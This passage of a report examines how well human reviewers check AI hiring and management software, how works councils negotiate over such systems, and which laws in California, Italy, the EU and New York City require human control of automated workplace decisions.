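| Qualified applicants still rejected | 40 | 20 | 36 |
| Applicants who go through | 260 | 315 | 299 |
| Share of these who are qualified | 62% | 57% | 55% |
| Wrong decisions in total | 140 | 155 | 171 |

The slow review cuts a qualified applicant's risk of wrongful rejection from 20% to 10%, while the quick one cuts it only to 18%. Both firms can still tell applicants that a person reviews every rejection.

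Even the slow review increases the number of wrong decisions, because it makes 35 new mistakes and corrects only 20. The pile contains so many unqualified people that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. The slow reviewer would have to restore fewer than 20 of the 700, or under 3%, to reduce the total.

But a wrongful rejection is the worse mistake. It deprives someone of a chance at a job and may deprive the employer of a good employee, while restoring an unqualified applicant may lead to one unnecessary interview. If a wrongful rejection counts for twice as much as an unnecessary interview, the slow review is worthwhile, because its corrections count for 40 and its mistakes for 35. The quick review still isn't, because its corrections count for 8 and its mistakes for 35. A firm that can't spare 37 hours would do better to review fewer applications properly than to glance at all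 of them.

### Which remedies have evidence

Several experiments support asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's answer, though none of them was about hiring. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a fictitious AI that was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Some participants saw the AI's assessment first, and others judged the case first. Across this and a second experiment, a wrong assessment reduced accuracy more among people who saw it before judging.

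Agudo and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's and then answered again. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues on the carbohydrate content of meals, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to copy a wrong one, but some still did.

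A recruiter who judges first has to read the application properly, so the employer loses much of the time it hoped to save. The employer could limit this to applicants near the cut-off, or to a sample. Hiding the score also achieves little if the recruiter bases her judgement on an AI summary and an AI rubric. Surati and colleagues suggest "intentional friction", such as having recruiters explain their reasoning before they see what the AI produced, but they haven't tested it.

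There is some evidence that training helps. Before choosing candidates, some participants in a study by Wilson and colleagues took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link two ideas, in this case race and social status. Taking the test first led participants to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job 13% more often. Some employers use similar tests in bias training, and the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include them in hiring training.

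Participants took the test in the same session, though, so the result doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Neumann found that the benefits of training people in evidence-based hiring soon faded. The test also draws attention to stereotypes, not to the software's mistakes. If an AI already favoured candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, the test could add to its bias. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, doesn't want to place all the responsibility on the people who use AI, and argues that the scientists who build the systems also have to make them less biased.

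None of these studies tested whether sampling rejections improves review. A sample is useful only if the person checking it can recognise a qualified applicant. The firm could avoid relying on that person by borrowing from Aka and colleagues' design. It would interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants along with the others, without telling the interviewer who had been rejected, and count how many of the rejected applicants passed.

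None of them tested the effect of tracking how often reviewers override the system either. A very low rate is a reason to investigate. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk reoffend. Officials don't see that figure when they use the system, so they may not know how much reason they have to doubt it.

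The override rate, however, is a poor measure of review quality. In the example of the 740 rejections, the slow reviewer overrides the screener 7.4% of the time and the quick one 5.3%, but the slow reviewer restores five times as many qualified people. A manager who set a target of 7% could get the quick reviewer to restore another dozen applicants almost at random. Tracking how restored applicants do at the next stage would be more useful. If the interviews at that stage identified qualified people perfectly, 36% of the applicants the slow reviewer restored would pass, compared with 10% of the quick reviewer's.

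## How do works councils and unions gain a say over these systems?

A recruiter who restores 20 wrongly rejected applicants doesn't change the screening criteria, so the system will make the same mistakes on the next vacancy. Works councils and unions can negotiate over the criteria, and sometimes over whether the firm uses the system. Their influence depends largely on whether the employer only has to tell them about a system or needs their agreement before using it.

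### Information, consultation, consent and joint design

Suppose a warehouse firm plans to buy software that gives each picker a target of 200 items an hour. If the works council has only a right to information, it learns the target and can warn staff, but the firm can go ahead. With a right to consultation, the council can argue for an allowance for heavy items, and the firm must listen but can refuse. If the firm needs the council's consent, the council can make the allowance a condition. In joint design, workers and managers decide together what the software should measure before setting a target.

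Germany's Works Constitution Act has rules on information, consultation and consent. Mondaq's *Part VI*, a legal guide for employers, explains the main ones.

| Step | What the employer has to do | German rule | What workers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell the works council what it needs to know to do its job | Section 80 | Nothing directly |
| Consultation | Discuss plans for new technology, including AI, early enough to consider the council's proposals | Section 90 | Whatever the employer accepts |
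| Consent | Reach agreement before introducing or using the system | Sections 87 and 94, for certain systems | The conditions of use, including which functions stay off |
| Joint design | Work out the purpose and criteria with workers | Left to agreements between the parties | The purpose and criteria |

Few of these rules were written for AI. According to CODALGMAN (2023), a research project on AI and algorithmic management, Germany regulates both mostly indirectly, through older laws, company and sectoral agreements, and the activities of unions and works councils.

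### Which systems need agreement in Germany and Austria

For software that manages employees, the most important German rule is Section 87(1) no. 6. It requires the works council's agreement to technical devices "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance (quoted in Bundestag research service, 2021). The courts have read "intended" broadly, so a device only has to be objectively capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer plans to do with it (Hornung and Lurtz, 2018).

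Mondaq's examples show how broadly this applies. A headset that lets a supervisor listen to calls counts, even if it records nothing. A firm's email system also counts, as does a company Facebook page where visitors can post about employees. Using a route planner once to check a mileage claim doesn't count, because it isn't systematic monitoring.

Software that scores the tone of calls or times the gaps between tasks clearly needs the works council's agreement under this test. A shift scheduler probably does too if it records who worked when. Another part of Section 87 gives the council a say over when shifts start and end, regardless of the software.

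A works council's say over CV screeners is less straightforward because applicants aren't employees yet. But Section 94 requires the council's consent to staff questionnaires and general principles of assessment, and Section 95 requires it for guidelines on whom to hire, including those drawn up with AI. A council could therefore argue that a filter rejecting every engineer with a Bachelor of Arts is a hiring guideline that needs its approval. A screener that logs which rejections each recruiter overrides can also monitor the recruiters.

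The right to consent to a system doesn't give the council the same power over each decision made with it. Mondaq cites a 2024 ruling by the Federal Labour Court that an employer's use of an unapproved questionnaire does not, by itself, entitle the council to refuse consent to a personnel measure, such as hiring someone. Before dismissing someone, the employer has to hear the council. A dismissal without a proper hearing is void, but the employer can still go ahead after the council objects.

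If the employer and the council can't agree on a system that needs the council's consent, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and a neutral person chairs. The committee's decision takes the place of an agreement, so the council can delay the warehouse software but can't block it forever. The committee might approve it with a smaller allowance for heavy items than the council wanted. This procedure matters because German works councils can't call strikes.

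The council can also get technical help. According to Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law*, the Act now treats an outside expert as necessary whenever the employer introduces or uses AI, so the council no longer has to prove that it needs one. It still has to agree on the details with the employer.

Under Section 96 of Austria's Labour Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's consent for monitoring systems that affect human dignity, and no outside body can override a refusal. Section 96a covers systems that process employees' data beyond general personal details and professional qualifications, as well as certain appraisal systems. For these, a conciliation board can replace the council's consent. The council's power therefore depends largely on how the parties classify a system. A camera that watches drivers'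 faces for tiredness is much more likely to count as affecting human dignity than a database of qualifications and shift requests. A representative in *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* wanted no AI without a works council agreement, but Austrian law does not guarantee this in every case.

### What agreements contain

A German works council usually puts its conditions into a works agreement, a contract with the employer that binds the firm and covers the employees the council represents. The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruling *1 ABR 31/19* (2021) quotes a 2010 agreement at a company identified as F GmbH. The agreement applies to every employee and to every workplace supported by information and communication systems. It covers changes to systems as well as their introduction, use and operation, so the firm can't easily argue that an update falls outside it.

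The works council at F GmbH can also demand negotiations when problems arise from an application or from the monitoring of performance and behaviour. It can therefore raise the subject again after months of use, when staff know how the system affects their work, but the right to negotiate doesn't guarantee a change.

*Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (2023) summarises a study by Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady of call centres at a German telecommunications company and a similar Norwegian one. Under agreements at the German company, management must consult the works council before buying new technology and set out the digital measures it plans for the next two years. It must also use AI to improve the working environment while protecting workers' privacy. The duty to consult before purchase fills a gap in the law, which requires the council's consent to introduce and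 use a system but doesn't stop an employer from signing a contract with a vendor first. Two years' notice also gives the council time to find an expert.

American unions have also negotiated contract clauses on AI, but the best-known ones concern creative work rather than HR decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the NewsGuild-CWA, a journalists' union, reported by May 2025 that more than three dozen newsroom agreements covered AI. The stronger agreements protect union members' work, require journalists to oversee output made with AI, and set enforceable limits on the employer's use of AI.

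The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The agreement it won protects writers' authorship and lets them choose whether to use AI, but it leaves open whether studios may train models on their work.

A newsroom's oversight clause would need changes to work for HR AI. A journalist who checks an AI-written article applies her professional judgement to her own kind of work, but an employee with a bad performance score needs someone else to check it, usually the manager who relies on it. The employee's union therefore also has to negotiate what that manager sees and when the employee can respond.

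Details like these determine whether a clause gives workers anything they can enforce. The wording below is an invented example for a firm that uses software to time tasks and recommend warnings.

| Subject | A clause that changes little | A clause workers could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision-maker | A human makes every final decision | A manager hears the employee and checks the original record before issuing a warning |
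| Banned uses of data | The firm respects employees' privacy | Nobody may use gaps of under ten minutes for discipline, and the firm withdraws any warning based on them |
| Access to criteria | The firm explains the system on request | The council receives every criterion and its weight a month before the system starts |
| Updates | The firm reports major changes | A new criterion or model version needs agreement, and the old one stays in use until then |
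| Disputes | The parties look for a solution together | Talks start within two weeks, conciliation follows, and the disputed function stays off meanwhile |

The last clause may matter most in practice. An employer that can keep using a disputed function during talks loses nothing by letting them drag on. Keeping the function off gives the employer a reason to settle, though a council could then delay talks to win unrelated concessions.

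### Whether employers keep to the rules

Evidence on compliance comes mostly from individual workplaces. INCODING, a research project that examined a German industrial company and a delivery service, found that neither works council could analyse the technology or influence its design. At the delivery service, where an app matches orders with available drivers, the works council claims that managers informally use the app's data to discipline workers. Management strongly denies this. A council that can't examine the system or its logs has little chance of proving such a claim.

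One of the Graz representatives had the same trouble checking whether an employer followed a works council agreement. Clauses on access to criteria and logs therefore also help the council enforce the rest of the agreement.

An outside authority can help when negotiations fail. At the Norwegian telecommunications company, management introduced AI-enabled software that increased surveillance and video monitoring that recorded workers' computer screens. The union couldn't reach a compromise with management and went to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. Doellgast says this brought management back to negotiations, though she considers the route less efficient than German co-determination, where agreement is mandatory. Going to the authority also works only when the system breaks data protection law. Social Europe points out that an employer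 can comply with that law and still set unreasonable targets.

### The OECD's experiment in three German firms

If employees know where a system will cause problems, consulting them could produce better software as well as fairer conditions. Milanez tested this in three German manufacturing firms for a 2025 OECD working paper, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*. Workers took part in a laboratory experiment with a simulated algorithmic management system, where they could see how changes to the design affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed which design to adopt.

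They agreed on designs that they thought would improve job quality and preserve the productivity gains. This suggests that the two aims don't always conflict, and that people with different interests can compromise when they have a working model to examine instead of a vendor's marketing material.

But the result is based on stakeholders' judgments, which are weaker evidence than measured output. Participants in a simulation don't have to work under the design for a year. Social Europe's article describes the experiment accurately in its main text, but its list of key insights goes further, claiming that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Showing that consultation improves both outcomes would require comparing real workplaces that introduced the same system with and without consultation.

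The German setting may also have helped, because managers in firms with works councils know they often need the council's agreement and so have a reason to take objections seriously. A manager who can overrule everyone might hold the same meeting and ignore the objections. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

### What firms mean by "consulted"

The OECD survey found that almost two-thirds of firms consult workers or their representatives. Consultation was one of the listed measures for governing the software, along with guidelines, audits and complaint channels. Nearly 90% of managers reported at least one of these measures.

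According to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, 63% of firms claim to consult workers, but they primarily consult managers. The figure may therefore include very little consultation of the people the software manages. TUAC represents trade unions at the OECD and wants stronger bargaining rights, so it has an interest in stressing this. Even so, a firm that asks only its shift managers about new scheduling software can truthfully report that it consulted workers.

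The answers also come from mid-level managers, who may know that a meeting took place but not whether it changed anything. Both an invitation to comment on a finished system and a six-month negotiation would count. The OECD itself calls for more research on how well such measures work.

Workers often know less about these systems than a high rate of consultation would suggest. In a survey reported in UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, 34% of respondents did not know whether their workplace was introducing such tools. UNI Europa is a union federation, and most respondents worked in telecommunications and information technology across Europe, so the figure can't be compared directly with the OECD's. A firm can also consult a few representatives while other workers remain unaware of the tools, if the representatives don't tell them.

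Consultation may still be worthwhile. Other surveys, summarised in the OECD's *AI and work*, link it to better outcomes for workers, though this may be because firms that consult their staff also treat them better in other ways. TUAC also cites evidence from Nordic countries that the software does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions, which requires much more than consultation.

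### Delay, expertise and ready-made software

Employers' most common complaint is that co-determination is slow and covers too much. According to Mondaq's *Voluntary Employee Representative Bodies In Germany*, many companies consider the Works Constitution Act outdated and overly restrictive. Bitkom (2023), the German digital industry's association, told a Bundestag committee that Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act should apply only when an employer actually uses data to monitor behaviour or performance. It also wanted employers and works councils to be able to conclude works agreements by email.

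Bitkom has a point about ordinary office software. A firm that has to negotiate over its email system because someone could count messages may spend months on a risk nobody intends to create. But Bitkom's proposal would make the council's rights depend on how the employer uses the data, which the council often can't see. At the delivery service, management denies using the data for discipline, so under that rule the council might have to prove its suspicion before it had a right to negotiate. A framework agreement like F GmbH's is probably a better way to reduce delay, because the parties settle the general rules once and negotiate only over what is unusual about each new system.

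Some research on robots suggests that works councils don't make new technology less productive. *ifo*, a Reporter.gr news report on a study by German economists, compares manufacturing plants with and without works councils before and after they introduced robots. Plants with councils were about 10% more productive beforehand, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and almost 30% more productive afterwards. Three years after the robots were introduced, production workers at plants with councils earned about 10% more than those at similar plants without one, although other employees' pay grew more slowly. This is only indirect evidence about scheduling or screening software, because the study looked at robots, and plants with councils may differ from the rest in other ways.

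Lack of expertise is a more serious problem, as INCODING's cases show. The right to an expert helps. It covers the use of AI as well as its introduction, so a council can ask for help again when the vendor updates a model. But an expert who visits twice a year can't watch how managers use a dashboard every day. Petzlberger, presenting OECD case studies in Austria, also concludes that works councils need technical support to oversee AI projects.

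Even a well-advised council may find that a vendor has already made the important choices. According to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2023), the union-linked foundation that funded Kalff and Simbeck's study, international corporate groups often introduce standardised systems in Germany without further checks, and therefore without involving employees. The local employer may not know how the system works either. Wedde (2020), in *Automatisierung im Personalmanagement*, a legal opinion for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, discusses the conflict between an employer's duty to inform the council and "not knowing".

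The council can still refuse particular functions or settings, because its right covers how the employer uses the software, whoever wrote it. When a group introduces one system everywhere, a company-level works council may be the right body to negotiate, and it has more influence over a vendor than one site does. Neither can easily retrain a model, so it is especially valuable that the telecommunications company must consult before purchase, when it can still choose another product.

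Many workers have no council or union that could use these rights. Drivers for a food delivery company had elected works councils in several of its "remote cities", delivery zones where only drivers work. In January 2026, the Federal Labour Court held that these zones could not elect their own councils because they lacked enough independent management, according to the National Law Review's *German Federal Labor Court* (2026). The drivers dealt with the company mainly through an app. An employer that replaces local managers with software can therefore also remove the basis for a local works council, although drivers may still be able to vote for a council at the main site.

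Employers without a works council can set up a voluntary employee forum, which may have rights to information and consultation but not consent. Social Europe proposes joint committees and a minimum set of legal rights for workers without representatives, as part of the planned EU Quality Jobs Act. Rejected applicants would still depend on representatives who answer to the firm's current employees.

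## Which forms of human control does the law now require?

Job applicants, and workers without a union or works council, depend on their individual legal rights. The newest laws mostly deal with dismissal. From July 2027, California will require a person to corroborate some dismissals that rest on software, and Italy has made a dismissal void if no human effectively decided on it. Neither rule covers hiring, although job applicants value a human decision more than any other form of control. EU data protection law does cover hiring, but its main protection applies only when software decides alone.

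An employer can try to get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone sign each one. The strength of these laws therefore depends on what they require that person to do, and on what happens if she does too little.

### California's rule on discipline and dismissal

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. The act applies to "automated decision systems", which use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified result, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgement (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). Calculators and databases don't count. According to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, attendance analytics, productivity scores and customer ratings could all qualify if they inform decisions about staff.

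An employer's duties depend on how heavily it relies on the system when it disciplines or dismisses someone.

| Reliance on the system | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|
| Solely | The law forbids this |
| Primarily | Have a person corroborate the decision, notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the employee's own data that the system used |
| Less than primarily | None of these things |

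If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The written notice must tell the employee that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact with questions.

In an example from The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026), software labels an employee chronically absent based on timecards. A reviewer sees in the personnel file that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer has to drop the finding.

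But the law lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or other information. If she only rereads the timecards, she will find the same absences and could corroborate the dismissal without learning about the leave. The dismissal might still break the law on leave, but the review would not have prevented it. In experiments, reviewers who had only the system's own information were also poor at spotting its mistakes.

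The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined. If a manager dismisses a worker with a low productivity score and says she already had doubts about him, the employer could claim that it relied mainly on her judgement, and skip the corroboration, the notice and the description of the data.

Once the authorities show that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the clause that shifts this burden of proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the main duties concern discipline and termination. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. The National Law Review interprets the clause as covering dismissals, but an employer might argue otherwise. An employee who never receives a notice may also not know that software played a part, and so have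 no reason to complain.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. A more critical article in The National Law Review (2026) points out that employees can't sue on their own behalf. They may be able to bring a case for the state under California's Private Attorneys General Act, but not to recover lost wages or damages for emotional distress. Someone dismissed because of a wrong score could therefore help prove a violation but receive no compensation under SB 947 for losing the job. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let people sue for their losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, but according to the article it is unlikely to advance.

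SB 947 applies to public and private employers, but only to decisions about discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't cover hiring, pay, shifts or targets. If a warehouse worker picks 188 items an hour against a target of 200, someone may have to check that the 188 is correct, but the law doesn't require anyone to consider whether the target was reasonable. A union can agree to waive the law, but only in a contract that sets pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management.

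The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, not on 1 January as The National Law Review states in its article on the two bills. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes two related laws that do take effect on 1 January. AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect data on employees' nervous systems, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires employers to say in certain layoff notices which jobs they are automating.

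### What the vetoed bill would have added

SB 947 was the second attempt by Senator Jerry McNerney and the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored it. Their first bill, SB 7, was much broader when it reached an Assembly committee in July 2025. Legislators weakened it before passing it in September, and Newsom vetoed it in October. The table compares the July version, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), with the version that passed, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), and with SB 947.

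| | SB 7 in July 2025 | SB 7 as passed and vetoed | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice that software is in use | To workers and job applicants | To workers and job applicants | Only after a decision to discipline or dismiss |
| Discipline and dismissal | No primary reliance on software; a human investigates | No sole reliance; a human reviews the output and any other relevant information if reliance is primary | No sole reliance; a human corroborates the decision if reliance is primary |
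| Appeal | Within 30 days | None | None |
| The worker's own data | Access and correction | A copy of the last 12 months' data | A description |
| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |

The appeal would have helped dismissed workers more than any other provision. The case would have gone to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision and had the power to overturn it. The employer would have had 14 business days to respond and, if the worker won, another 21 to correct the decision, which for a dismissed worker meant getting the job back.

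Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that an appeal was unnecessary if a human already had to take part in the decision. They said appeals conflicted with at-will employment, under which an American employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason. They also cited an estimate by the consultancy Encina Advisors that appeals and data requests would cost California businesses over $1 billion a year if even a fraction of employees used them. They added that a small restaurant with one manager would have to pay an outsider to hear an appeal.

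The unions replied that a second reviewer was needed to guard against confirmation bias. They also said few people would use the new rights, because these covered only discipline and dismissal. The restaurant example is a good reason to exempt very small employers, but not to deny an appeal to workers at a large warehouse firm.

The two sides also disagreed about how much an employer should be able to rely on software. The business groups gave the example of a system that detects missing safety equipment. A supervisor can't watch everyone, so the employer would have to rely mainly on the system. The unions argued that losing a job is serious enough to justify checking evaluations or samples of someone's work first. The version that passed was a compromise that let employers rely primarily on software if a human reviewed the output.

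The unions and their allies cited a survey by the CV-writing website ResumeBuilder in their letter supporting SB 947. The survey found that 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and that 20% of those let it make final decisions without human input. If the figures are right, about 12% of managers let AI make final decisions alone. The ban on relying "solely" on software would change little for the rest, so the rules on "primary" reliance matter much more.

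Newsom shared the concern about harm to workers but objected to requiring notices even for harmless tools. He also thought the limit on customer ratings would take away a useful way to reward good employees. He wanted to see first how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked, according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). CalChamber (2025) welcomed the veto and offered to work on a more targeted approach.

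McNerney's new bill dropped the advance notices. An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 947* required an independent human investigation whenever software helped with a decision to discipline or dismiss someone, and it kept the limit on customer ratings. By June 2026, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), the bill required an investigation only when the employer relied primarily on software, and it no longer included the limit on ratings.

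Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show further cuts to the bill. Legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages. Later they replaced the right to a copy of one's data with a right to a description. They also limited the bill to employees and dropped "deactivation" (a platform closing a worker's account). These last two changes removed the protection for gig workers, whom platforms often manage almost entirely through software. Uber and Lyft were among the companies that had registered opposition.

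SB 947 is stronger than the vetoed bill, SB 7, in one respect: it forbids the employer from using an output that turns out to be wrong. SB 7 would have required a human to review the output, but it didn't specify what followed if the output was wrong.

The loss of advance notice matters most for quotas. SB 7 would have required employers to describe each quota that software set or measured, and the penalty for missing it. Workers still couldn't have changed the quota, but they would have known about it before their employer disciplined them.

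The Chamber and its allies still opposed SB 947 in June 2026, citing compliance costs and the risk of lawsuits. Yet the final law is close to what they had said they could accept a year earlier, when they did not object in principle to disclosure where software could lead to discipline or dismissal. The unions lost the appeal but welcomed the result. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation, called it a clear example for other states, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026).

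California's job applicants have some protection under the separate privacy regulations Newsom mentioned, which SB 947 leaves in place. From January 2027, they give people the right to notice, information and sometimes an opt-out when a larger business uses automated technology for decisions such as hiring. But the regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

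### Italy makes some dismissals void

Italy's Legislative Decree 179/2026 gives dismissed employees a stronger remedy than California's $500 penalty, which leaves the dismissal in place. Under the decree, a dismissal is void if no human effectively made the decision.

Italy also dropped hiring from its rule. In June 2026, the government gave preliminary approval to a draft that barred AI from deciding alone on hiring, dismissal or discipline and required a responsible person to remain accountable. Erboli (2026), in *Italy approves draft AI decrees*, noted that the draft still needed parliamentary review. noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* reports the approval of the final decree, which excludes the selection of candidates. Italian applicants therefore have to rely on EU law.

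Employees' protection will depend largely on what courts mean by an effective decision. An Italian judge may have to rule on whether a manager's signature on a dismissal letter is enough if the manager hasn't read the file. A Dutch court has already dealt with a similar question under EU data protection law.

### When a human's involvement is only symbolic

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention,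 give their point of view and contest the decision.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court rejected the argument because Uber had failed to show that the reviewers had the knowledge and influence to make a real difference, and because they hadn't spoken to the drivers. It considered their involvement little more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated.

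In another ruling the same day, the court required Uber to explain automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, such as matching them with passengers and setting fares. Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold all explanation.

The reasoning could help applicants. If software removes 370 of 400 applications before a recruiter reads the rest, those 370 applicants have a good argument that software alone rejected them. If a recruiter confirmed all 370 rejections with one click, they could cite the Uber ruling and argue that her involvement was symbolic. But courts elsewhere don't have to follow that ruling, and closing a driver's account differs from rejecting an applicant.

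A ruling by the EU's highest court may help job applicants more. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A job applicant could argue the same about a screening score that largely determines whom a recruiter invites to interview. She would still need evidence of how the recruiter used the score, which rejected applicants rarely have.

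Individuals can enforce the GDPR by complaining to a data protection authority or suing for damages. Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives an employer far more reason to take a review seriously than a $500 penalty does, at least if someone finds out that the review was a formality.

### The AI Act regulates oversight, not each decision

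The EU's AI Act classes many HR systems as high-risk, including those for filtering applications, evaluating candidates and deciding on promotion or dismissal. The category also includes AI that monitors performance or allocates tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must assign this role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. It must tell applicants and employees when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

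These duties cover most of what a reviewer needs, but they don't require her to review any particular application. A firm could train a recruiter, give her the power to reverse any of the 370 rejections, and arguably comply even if she opened only a few. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, but not to a new decision. National authorities enforce the oversight duties, and individuals can complain to them.

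According to noze, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, and some press reports still give the original start date of 2 August 2026. A CV screener is normally a standalone system, so its developer and the employers who use it have until December 2027 to comply with Articles 14 and 26.

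The Act also doesn't cover software outside its definition of AI, as Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* points out. An employer therefore has fewer duties if its rota program follows fixed rules written by a person, even though the effect on staff may be the same.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to what employees ask for, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

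A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to end the contract. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing so. This protection removes one reason for a reviewer to approve whatever the software recommends.

Workers can also demand an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, with written reasons for the most serious ones. They can ask for a review, and the platform has to reply within two weeks. If the decision violated their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. At least every two years, it has to evaluate how its automated systems affect workers, with their representatives taking part.

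A platform must tell people applying to work through it about the automated systems it uses in recruitment and limit the data it processes, but only people who already work through the platform have the right to a review.

The directive and California's SB 947 protect almost opposite groups. SB 947 covers a warehouse employee but not ride-hailing drivers who work as independent contractors, and the directive does the reverse.

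### Will ordinary EU employees get similar rights?

The European Commission is considering rules for conventional employment in a planned Quality Jobs Act. Twelve trade unions and 22 employer organisations took part in a first consultation in December 2025 and January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push* (2026). A second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. Infobae's *Bruselas consulta a sindicatos y patronales sobre la futura Ley de Empleo* (2026) reports that the Commission is looking at rules to make automated decisions transparent, put them under human oversight and prevent excessive surveillance.

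The Commission has not decided whether to include an explicit right to contest decisions made by algorithms, according to Money.ro's *UE pregătește noi reguli pentru piața muncii*. Without that right, employees might learn that they had received a poor algorithmic rating but have no way to get a new decision. California's legislature ended up with much the same arrangement, in which workers can find out about a decision but have no right to a new one.

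The European Trade Union Confederation has called for a directive on AI at work. The article in Social Europe sets out a similar programme in more detail. That programme would require risk assessments and independent human review, ban intrusive surveillance, and hold employers responsible for software they buy from vendors. Collective bargaining would also cover the introduction and design of these systems.

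Employers, at least in Poland, have been more concerned about other parts of the plan. Otto, in *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie*, reports that proposals on subcontracting worried businesses most. Robert Lisicki of Lewiatan, a Polish employers' confederation, said the Commission had given a balanced account of AI and algorithmic management that stressed both the strategic importance of adopting such tools and the need to look at worker protection. But he was giving a preliminary view of how the Commission described the problem, not endorsing a right to human review, and one national confederation can't speak for the 22 employer organisations that responded.

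As of 26 October 2026, the Commission had not published its proposal but planned to do so by the end of the year, according to Playtech's *Quality Jobs Act și managerul algoritmic* (2026). Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hopes the Commission will adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so employees can't use any of these rights yet.

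### New York City's audit and notice

New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring, which SB 947 and the Italian decree leave out. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion has needed an independent bias audit less than a year old. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

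If the tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, women's impact ratio in the audit is 0.7 (21 divided by 30). The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require an employer to drop a tool with a low ratio, but the employer could still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

The notice has to tell candidates how to ask for an alternative selection process, such as a human evaluation, but the city's rules don't require the employer to provide one. The law also provides no appeal. Its main safeguard, the audit, is the form of control that job seekers valued least.

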